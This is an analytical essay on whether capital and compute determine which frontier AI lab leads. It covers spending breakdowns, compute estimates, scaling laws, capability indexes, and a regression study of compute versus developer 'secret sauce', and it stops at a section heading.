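# Do money and compute decide which AI lab leads? Capital, research teams and shared vocabulary

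## What does a lab buy with money, and what would it mean for money to decide the race?

A frontier lab is an organisation whose best model is among the most capable in the world at the time. A model here is a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text, and increasingly from practice at tasks, to answer questions, write code and do office or scientific work. Nobody keeps an official list of frontier labs. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, published a ranking on 27 October 2026 in which Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and a Google model came next. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers those three labs and the ones inside Meta and SpaceX (SpaceX's lab was formerly xAI). Much of what outsiders know about the labs' spending comes from estimates by Epoch AI, a research group.

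The leading labs spend billions of dollars a year, and some spend tens of billions, but the biggest spender does not always have the best model. Whether money decides who leads depends first on what it buys.

### The bill

Most of it is computing power, or compute. Epoch AI broke down the 2025 expenses of Anthropic and of two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai:

| Share of expenses | Anthropic (2025) | MiniMax (January–September 2025) | Z.ai (January–June 2025) |
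| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for running models | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including all other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The Anthropic column is rough because it rests on press reports of the company's own projections. The other two columns come from documents that MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish before listing their shares. Anthropic's spending has since grown, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in 2023.

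A lab can own its chips or rent them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The labs inside Google and Meta use the parent company's chips, which they share with its other businesses. Either way, someone has to build the data centre, and one that draws a gigawatt (roughly the consumption of 800,000 American homes) costs about $38 billion up front. In Epoch AI's model of such a site, the yearly cost is $8.5 billion once the purchase price is spread over the life of the equipment. The model's assumptions about prices and usage imply that electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion of that. Although power costs much less than chips, a shortage of it can stop a project.

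The other well-known expense is researchers. *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, a 2025 essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes star researchers with pay packages in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Labs also buy data by licensing text and paying experts to write and grade examples. They now use models to generate some of their training material, so part of the cost of data is included in what they spend on compute.

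### Training, experiment and inference compute

The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about a thousand trillion of them per second at its peak. Because labs use many kinds of chip, analysts measure a lab's total capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it.

Training compute is the compute used in the run that produces a released model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A single H100 running at full speed would need more than 300 years to reach the lower figure. For the later GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has historically used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-number generation of GPT as for the one before, except for GPT-5.

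Experiment compute is the compute spent on trial runs that test ideas before a final training run. Outsiders tend to overlook it, though it probably costs more than the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that the final runs behind its released models took only 9.6% of this. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The remainder includes synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments. These shares are based on dollars. Final runs would have a larger share if measured in FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

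Inference compute is the compute used to run a finished model, for customers or for the lab's own research. OpenAI serves around a billion users, and Epoch AI estimates that inference used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Inference and research compute are becoming harder to separate because researchers now hand coding work to AI agents. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of such agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month.

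All of these uses compete for the same computing capacity, so a lab with a popular product has less left for research unless it can get more chips.

### From capital to capability

Several steps separate a lab's money from a model, and any of them can fail. The lab pays for a working data centre, uses it to run experiments, and combines the ideas that survive testing in a training run, which produces the model.

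A lab can have money and still lack the computing capacity it needs. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus for its share sale. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion and found the industry still short of compute, partly because some of the money goes to leases and power contracts for later years. Data centers also take time to build. Epoch AI, which tracks construction from satellite images, allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, and longer if power or cooling is missing. Some countries would struggle to supply the electricity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* equates 30 gigawatts with about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity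 and 90% of Britain's.

A lab that rents compute may also have to compete with its suppliers for it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are rivals as well as suppliers and could "prioritize their own compute needs" (summarised by Forlini, 2026, in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, for *Fortune*). A lab with a rich parent company doesn't get all of its parent's compute either. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Google DeepMind has to share the other half with products such as recommendation systems.

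Labs also use only part of the speed of their working chips. For their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assumed that the main phase of training runs at 15% to 35% of the chips' peak speed. Experiments usually use less, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. Two labs with identical fleets could therefore complete quite different numbers of experiments.

A lab also has to learn something from its experiments. A trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and frontier labs have many plausible directions to test at once, so they spend heavily to find out which ideas work at scale. Researchers' judgement matters most directly here, because a lab that chooses its experiments badly or misreads the results uses the same compute and learns less.

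Next comes the big training run, in which the lab may tie up tens of thousands of chips for months on one combination of ideas. If a flaw in the data or code surfaces late, it can be too expensive to fix. Even a good model may not put the lab in the lead, because a rival may finish first, or study the released model and copy what works. The model may also not reach customers. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first by four points while nobody could use it.

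Good models also bring in money by attracting customers. According to Forlini, Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. So if the richest labs turn out to have the best models, that may be partly because good models made them rich.

### Scaling laws

Labs are willing to bet so much on one run because they can partly predict the result. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a model's performance rises with its training compute. A simple version is

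$$L = E + \frac{A}{C^{b}}$$

Here *L* is the model's error when it predicts the next piece of text, and *C* is training compute. *E* is the error that would remain with any amount of compute, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers find *A* and *b* by training a series of small models, then extend the curve to the large model they are considering.

The exponent *b* is small, so progress is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), which made the idea famous, fitted a version without the floor and found a *b* of about 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times the compute.

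The constants depend on the recipe, meaning the model design, data and training method. A lab with a better recipe has a lower curve, so it gets more performance from the same *C*. Analysts account for this higher compute efficiency with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor. If a lab needs only a third of the usual compute to reach a given error, its factor is three. A lab can buy *C* directly, but to raise the factor it has to discover a better recipe or copy one.

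Another limit of the formula is that it predicts error on text, which no customer cares about for its own sake. Lower error tends to go with better answers and code, but the connection is loose, and labs now get much of their improvement from later stages of training and from letting the model compute for longer on each question. Sequoia Capital counts this longer computation as a second scaling law.

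### Capability indexes

Saying which lab leads requires a score. Epoch AI finds that single tests, called benchmarks, tend to saturate within one to three years, after which they no longer distinguish between the best models. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score.

According to its methodology, the current Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the score. Of coding's 25 percentage points, 15 come from a test of whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's change, and 10 come from tasks the model carries out by typing commands into a computer.

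Artificial Analysis replaces its tests as they saturate, so scores can change even when the models don't. VentureBeat reported that the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below when version 4.0 arrived in January 2026. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1. On 27 October, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 came first on version 5 with 58. The lower score doesn't show that the frontier slipped back, because between the two results the company had replaced five of the nine tests and revised the other four. Some of those changes came in September, when it dropped a science test that the best models had saturated and gave more weight to questions it keeps private to prevent gaming.

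Gaps between labs are just as sensitive to the version. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) grew from 3 points to 12 with the change to version 5. The researcher Sebastian Raschka, who republishes the scores, dates each set because differences between versions may come from the tests as well as the models. The company now has a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time.

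The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same purpose but uses a different method. Epoch AI collects scores on 41 benchmarks and estimates how hard each one is from the results of models tested on several of them. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, for example, scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. With enough overlapping results, Epoch AI can place every benchmark and model on one scale, even if two models were never tested on the same benchmark. It then fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, which converts an index value back into an expected score. Because the scale is a statistical fit, new results can shift it somewhat.

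### Three claims about money

People who argue about money in AI often run together three claims:

- Money is necessary to lead. No lab reaches the front without spending on something like the scale of the richest. A single cheap leader would refute this.
- Money is sufficient to lead. Whoever spends the most ends up in front. A single lavish laggard would refute this, provided it had had enough time.
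- Money is the best single predictor of who leads. Someone allowed to know only one fact about each lab should ask what it spends. Exceptions do not refute this; it fails only if some other fact predicts better across all the labs.

If every serious contender already has enough money to compete, money could be necessary and still be a poor guide to which of them is ahead.

Anthropic commits itself to the view that compute is necessary when it writes in its prospectus that its work "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". It is hard to find anyone who argues outright that compute is sufficient. The closest may be OpenAI's pitch to investors, which Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI was presenting its larger supply of compute as a reason to back it. Kim thought Anthropic would probably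 suffer for having underestimated demand. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had complained of unnamed rivals who "pull the risk dial too far".

The most frequently quoted argument for compute is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess and speech recognition, for instance, they outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. But Sutton was comparing methods over decades in which computing got cheaper for everybody, and he did not say which of two companies with the same methods would win.

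Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calls the scaling of compute "the key physical trend driving frontier AI progress". That claim is about the whole field, and the same article describes the five developers with the most compute as "not necessarily the leaders in model quality".

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that it was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He still saw a role for large amounts of compute, but doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would by itself transform everything.

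Sequoia Capital went further in 2025 and called talent "the new bottleneck in AI", because it thought compute was becoming abundant. By May 2026 the price of an hour on a chip had risen about 30% in the year, according to Epoch AI, which weakens that premise. Sequoia's other point, that "large-scale clusters alone are insufficient", does not depend on compute being abundant. Others think the scarce resource is know-how, meaning the internal tools, working habits and unwritten recipes that a group builds up over years. If they are right, a rich newcomer could hire every member of a good team and still have to wait while those people learned to work together.

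## How much of the difference between models does training compute explain?

If know-how matters, labs that use the same training compute should produce models of different quality. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, MIT researchers Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) measured this difference using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of the spread in test scores goes with training compute, how much with the release date and how much with the company behind the model.

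The test is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, with scores adjusted so that random guessing earns zero. Most of the models come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing open-weight models. Many are variants of one another, since 770 of the leaderboard's entries come from 211 base models. Only 122 of the 809 models come from the ten companies counted as major developers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. Training compute is calculated as six FLOP times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text.

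### The equation

The study rests on one regression:

$$\ln\left(\frac{y_i}{1-y_i}\right)=\beta_0+\beta_c\log_{10}c_i+\delta_t+\nu_j+\varepsilon_i$$

- *y*ᵢ is the score of model *i*, as a fraction. The left side is the log-odds of that score. Going from 90% to 95% is harder than going from 50% to 55%, and the log-odds scale allows for this.
- *c*ᵢ is training compute, and *β*_c is the rise in log-odds that goes with each tenfold increase in it.
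- *δ*ₜ is the period effect, the same for every model released in one of three periods of nine months to a year. It stands for shared algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that spread through the whole field.
- *ν*ⱼ is the developer effect, or "secret sauce". It is the amount by which a company's models consistently beat (or miss) what their compute and date predict.
- *ε*ᵢ is the model effect, which is everything left over: specialisation, lucky choices, and errors in the data.
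- *β*₀ is a constant. It sets the starting level, that of a small developer in the earliest period.

The estimated *β*_c is 0.79. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Ten times the compute raises its log-odds to 0.79, so its odds are e^0.79, or about 2.2, and its score is 2.2/3.2, or about 69%. The same tenfold increase raises a score of 10% to about 20%, and a score of 90% to about 95%.

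An efficiency gain that makes compute go *M* times as far adds *β*_c log₁₀ *M* to the log-odds. The authors find that shared progress between the earliest and latest periods made compute go 7.5 times as far. The base-10 logarithm of 7.5 is 0.875, and multiplying it by the *β*_c of 0.79 gives 0.69, so a model at 50% would rise to about 67% with no extra compute.

| Advantage in compute or efficiency | Added log-odds | A score of 50% becomes |
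| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 0.24 | 56% |
| 7.5-fold | 0.69 | 67% |
| 10-fold | 0.79 | 69% |
| 41-fold | 1.27 | 78% |
| 5,000-fold | 2.92 | 95% |

On these estimates, all of the 7.5-fold gain came by mid-2024, since the period effect is 0.70 for the middle period and 0.69 for the last. The field probably kept learning after that, but labs were by then moving effort into reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which the estimates exclude.

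### Why 32% and 80–90% are both true

Across all 809 models, training compute explains 32% of the variation in scores. Developer effects explain 14%, model effects 47%, and shared progress most of the small remainder. Among the major developers, compute's share rises to about 45%. Developer effects reach 34% in one subgroup. These shares come from a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit.

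Yet Mertens and colleagues also say that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. The underlying figures are 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the earliest period in their data, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the latest. Percentages like these depend on where one starts counting, because a logarithm has no natural zero. The change from one model to the other is easier to interpret, and the authors break it down as well. They do the same for the smallest major-developer models to score at least 15%:

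| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Smallest model above 15%: Google's Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Nvidia's Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The 32% measures how well compute predicts which models in a mixed group score higher. The 80 to 90% is compute's share of the growth in the best score over two years. By the paper's figures, the top model's compute grew about 5,000-fold in that time, while shared methods improved 7.5-fold, so compute accounts for most of that growth. Similarly, age explains nearly all of the difference in height between a child of three and the same person at twenty, but very little of the difference among the adults in a room.

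The right-hand column of the table covers models well behind the frontier. Minitron scores slightly higher than Flan-UL2 with about a fiftieth of the compute, which the authors attribute about equally to shared progress and Nvidia's own methods. Including small developers, the compute needed to reach 15% fell by a factor of nearly 8,000.

If one lab trains with twice its rival's compute at a given moment, the regression predicts a modest advantage, 56% against 50%. But models from the same developer differ in compute efficiency by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles, even after adjusting for release date, and that difference is worth 28 points to a model at 50%. The data include specialised variants, so labs' flagship models probably differ by less, but differences in efficiency could still easily hide the effect of doubling compute.

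Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company is likely to keep a lead without superior access to compute. Their evidence bears mostly on whether compute is necessary over several years, and much less on whether it is the best predictor of which well-funded lab is ahead this year.

The results for large models suggest that compute may matter less among them. Restricting the regression to the 61 larger models from major developers lowers *β*_c from 0.79 to 0.47, so a tenfold increase in compute raises a score of 50% to only 61%. Developer effects also differ widely in that group. OpenAI's exceeds Meta's by 0.70, which at the lower slope is equivalent to about 31 times as much compute, though that estimate rests on few models and partly on guesses about their compute. In the full sample, the effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI correspond to roughly 9 to 13 times the efficiency of small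 developers, but the standard errors are nearly as large as the estimates. The study therefore gives clear evidence that some companies have a secret sauce, but its estimates for the leading companies are imprecise.

### The compute of closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely publish how large their models are. Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from LifeArchitect.ai's *Models Table* for 16 models. The table puts GPT-4.5 at 5.4 trillion parameters, and they calculated that training it took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

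This is probably much too high. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives a rough estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 60 times lower. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range for the cluster OpenAI used, 100,000 H100s for 165 days, the chips could have done only 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP if every one had run at peak speed the whole time, or 5 × 10²⁶ at a more realistic 35% of peak.

If the lower Epoch AI estimate is right and the rest of the regression is unchanged, compute contributes 1.5 (about 60% of the total) to GPT-4.5's gain over Llama 2 70B, instead of 2.9. The model effect of −1.3 also disappears, so GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency may be mostly an error in the compute estimate.

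Llama 2 70B is an odd starting point too, because OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023, within the study's earliest period. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, compute at the actual frontier grew perhaps 3-fold on Epoch AI's estimates, or about 24-fold under the most generous realistic assumptions about the cluster, both far below 5,000-fold.

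The authors knew that the closed-model figures were uncertain and repeated the analysis without them. The best late model is then DeepSeek V3, at 73.2%. The rise from Llama 2 70B comes to 1.8 in log-odds, of which they credit 1.5 to compute. (Their table prints the total as 2.5, which fits neither the two scores nor the sum of the parts.)

But the study may overstate DeepSeek V3's compute. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The study's compute figure, 10^25.8 FLOP, matches a count of all 671 billion. Counting only the active parameters would cut the compute about 18-fold and its contribution from 1.5 to about 0.5. An overcount might also explain why DeepSeek comes out as the least efficient of the ten major developers, at only 2.3 times the efficiency of small ones.

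The finding that more compute goes with better scores still holds across hundreds of open models whose sizes are public. The 80 to 90% figure has much weaker support because it depends on a few models at the top.

### One exam, and models tuned for it

Microsoft's developer effect is a factor of 60, close to the highest in the study, but few people would rank Microsoft's own models among the best of this period. Its best-known models, the Phi series, are small, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions them as an example of what synthetic training data can do. Data written to resemble exam questions and textbooks could raise a model's exam score a lot without making it equally good at other work. In the regression on larger models, Microsoft's effect drops below those of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

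Small models also look efficient because of how people count training compute. If a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, the usual figure covers only the small model. Mertens and colleagues list such teacher models among the possible ingredients of the "secret sauce", so part of a developer effect may come from compute used to train another model.

Other tests give somewhat different splits. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the estimated contribution of shared progress rises from a factor of 7.5 to 11, and the gap between a developer's more and less efficient models widens from 41-fold to 186-fold. Compute still accounts for about three quarters of the top scores. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how long people took to complete consulting, data analysis and management tasks using different models. It attributes 56% of the time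 saved by newer models to training compute and 44% to everything else, including users getting better at working with AI.

A lab can lead on one kind of task and trail on another, so no single figure for training compute can predict its rank on both. GPT-4.5 has the highest MMLU-Pro score in the study, but Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (166 to 164) but behind it on software engineering (164 to 167).

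### After March 2025

The study excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because it had no data on the compute these models use while answering. With the ten included, the shares of variation stayed the same, but progress at the frontier depended less on scale.

Reasoning models have since become the norm, and they changed how much performance developers get from training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, where a model learns to predict text, as for the post-training that follows. Around September 2024, they found ways to make post-training much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques gave the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. For a model like GPT-4.5, that would mean spending about $20 million on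 pre-training instead of $200 million, with the same $2 million for post-training. With these techniques, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, probably with less training compute.

OpenAI's spending on research and development compute nearly doubled at the same time, to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Mertens and colleagues count only the compute behind each released model and leave out experiment compute, which costs several times more. If a lab spends billions on experiments and finds a better recipe, the resulting gain counts as secret sauce in their regression. A large developer effect is therefore compatible with money deciding who leads, provided that the money went into experiments.

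The estimate can also err in the opposite direction and overstate the effect of compute, because labs with more compute tend to have stronger staff and better data. The developer effect absorbs whatever stays constant at a company, but a company's largest run often gets its best people and cleanest data too, and *β*_c then includes their effect. Success also brings in money for the next run, which is another reason not to read the slope as cause and effect. Random errors in the compute figures, however, flatten the fitted slope. The net effect of these biases is unknown.

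### Efficiency gains that need scale

The regression assumes that better methods improve training by the same factor regardless of the size of the run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the largest gains from better methods in the history of language models probably depended on the size of the run.

"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" reports experiments to find the sources of a gain in pre-training efficiency, which an earlier study had estimated at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The researchers took a small modern model, replaced its components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, all the tested changes reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying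 the separate results would have predicted 21.7. Adding published estimates for improvements they did not test, such as better data, raised the total to about 76, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

So they trained models of increasing size with two designs: the Transformer, which underlies nearly all current language models, and the LSTM, which came before it. They fitted a scaling law to each. The exponent was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two errors equal gives the compute that an LSTM needs to match a Transformer:

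$$C_{\text{LSTM}} \propto C_{\text{Transformer}}^{\,0.093/0.067}\approx C_{\text{Transformer}}^{\,1.39}$$

The Transformer's advantage, the ratio of the two, therefore grows as compute to the power 0.39, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, it rose from 7.9-fold at a higher error to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating this trend to a typical large training run of 2023 gives a factor of 352 for the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers.

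The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, under which developers make models smaller and train them on more text for the same compute, also depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it produced a 3.7-fold gain by 2023, and that all other changes together produced a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplied by the gain from the first scale-dependent change, these give a total of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, they compare the logarithms, and on that basis the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

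For a small run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate that methods improved only about 20-fold over the same period. So if two labs read the same paper, the one with more compute gets more out of it. If an idea does little at small scale, a lab may also need a lot of compute to notice that it is good. Both effects make money more important than a simple split between "compute" and "algorithms" suggests.

Epoch AI points out, though, that the fitted lines extend about five orders of magnitude past the data. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold, even with the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed.

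The finding also applies more to history than to today's rivals, who all use some form of Transformer. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with one built from older components, the exponents were nearly the same (0.093 and 0.089). Mertens and colleagues tested whether compute had become more productive over the period they studied. The slope rose from 0.64 to 0.80, as scale-dependent progress would predict, but the change could easily have arisen by chance.

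*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that a single efficiency multiplier is the wrong model, but offers another explanation of the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because their labs were scaling up. With less compute, they might have looked for and found methods that help small runs.

### Better data, and newer estimates

Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with training data, and a newer study suggests that data matters more than model design. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026) took a public model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained the combinations from scratch. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data were worth a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes were worth a factor of 3.7. The two hardly interacted, so a lab could have had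 most of the benefit of either without the other.

These runs were also tiny by frontier standards. The experimenters suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text. They add that newer designs may have been useful mainly for keeping huge runs from breaking down, which a small experiment cannot measure.

Estimates of how fast overall efficiency improves vary widely, mostly because they hold different things fixed. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates about 1.6 times a year for a given model size and dataset. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 times a year, based on the falling price of running open models. The 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues found is equivalent to a little over 3 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models of similar capability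 directly and gives a central estimate of 10 times a year, with individual results from 2 to 400.

The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute any developer has needed to match a level of capability already reached. Such estimates are fitted to a handful of models and can be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that this rate, sustained for a year, would imply a gain of 5¹² (about 240 million) times. Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between 2 and 50. Catching up may well be faster than progress at the frontier, because a follower can train on the outputs of the model it is chasing, while the leader has no such model to learn from.

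## Do the labs with the most compute have the best models, and get there first?

A single released model accounts for only a small part of the compute a lab uses. A lab with a large fleet of chips can run more experiments, start again when a training run fails, and let its models work longer on each question. So if compute decides which lab leads, the labs with the largest fleets should produce the best models.

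### Compute in use at the end of 2025

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for the five developers that it believes have the most compute. The figures cover everything a lab uses for research, training and inference in December 2025, whoever owns the chips:

| Lab | Median estimate (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
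| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Labs rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this, mostly from electrical power, spending on compute and known data centres. It sets a range for each uncertain quantity, draws from those ranges many times, and reports the median result and the range that holds 90% of the results. Epoch AI says the inputs involve some guesswork.

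Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this growth to H100-equivalents, from 103,000 to 1.74 million. Compute grew about 17-fold while power grew less than 10-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt.

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are the widest because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between the lab, cloud customers and other products. DeepMind could have had anywhere from 58% to 146% of OpenAI's median, and Epoch AI says only that OpenAI "may have had a narrow lead". Epoch AI is much more confident that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, even though those two ranges also overlap. If an assumption about chips is wrong for every lab, all the estimates move up or down together and their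 order stays the same.

Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could handle dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. SpaceXAI's fleet is about 60% of that size, so none of the five lacked the chips for a large run.

### Owning chips and using them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Of the five, only Google and Meta have a lab in the table above. Oracle mainly rents out its chips. Microsoft and Amazon do train their own large models, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer* describes Google's and Meta's labs as "much more advanced" and presumes that they use much more compute.

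So a forecaster who picked the leading labs by how much compute they owned would have been badly wrong. But I don't count Microsoft and Amazon as clean counterexamples to the claim that money is sufficient, because they spent most of theirs on chips to run their own products and to rent to the labs that were building the best models, rather than on trying to build the best model themselves. Microsoft is the more awkward case, since it also had rights to OpenAI's technology. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, think Microsoft failed to make good use of those rights.

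### Compute beside index scores

The next table shows each lab's best score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index beside its compute. The January scores come from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. The July scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), and the November scores come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and its page on the top-scoring model, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

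| Lab | Compute, December 2025 (millions) | January 2026 (version 4.0) | 17 July 2026 (version 4.1) | 17 November 2026 (version 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 50 | 59 | 62 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 48 | 50 or less | 60 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 49 | 60 | 65 |
| Meta | 1.00 | below 48 | 51 | 50 or less (27 October) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | below 48 | 54 | 50 or less (27 October) |

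Scores can be compared only within a column, because the tests changed between columns. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro topped the index with 57 in February, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, but scored only 30 by the end of September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

Small gaps within a column don't mean much either. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its automatic graders and one of its tests in August, most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. January's top three models were all within 2.7 points of each other.

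A lab can also raise its model's score by spending more on inference compute. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much. Claude Fable 5.2, November's leader, costs $26.54 per index task, more than three times the $7.76 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scores five points lower.

First place has changed hands often. OpenAI had it in January and Google in February. Anthropic took it on 9 June with Claude Fable 5 and still had it on 1 September, with a newer model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had tied Anthropic by 7 September, when Artificial Analysis gave both companies a score of 53. Anthropic led again for one day, on 27 October, until Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google one point ahead with a model that only selected customers could use. Anthropic regained first place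 in November.

All of these leaders are among the three labs with the most compute. Meta and SpaceXAI got close at times. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 and OpenAI's best model equally, at 61, although SpaceXAI had the smallest of the five labs' compute fleets and OpenAI had the largest. About a week later, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which scored six points higher than its predecessor. The ranking on any given day depends largely on which lab released a model most recently.

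### The rank correlation, by hand

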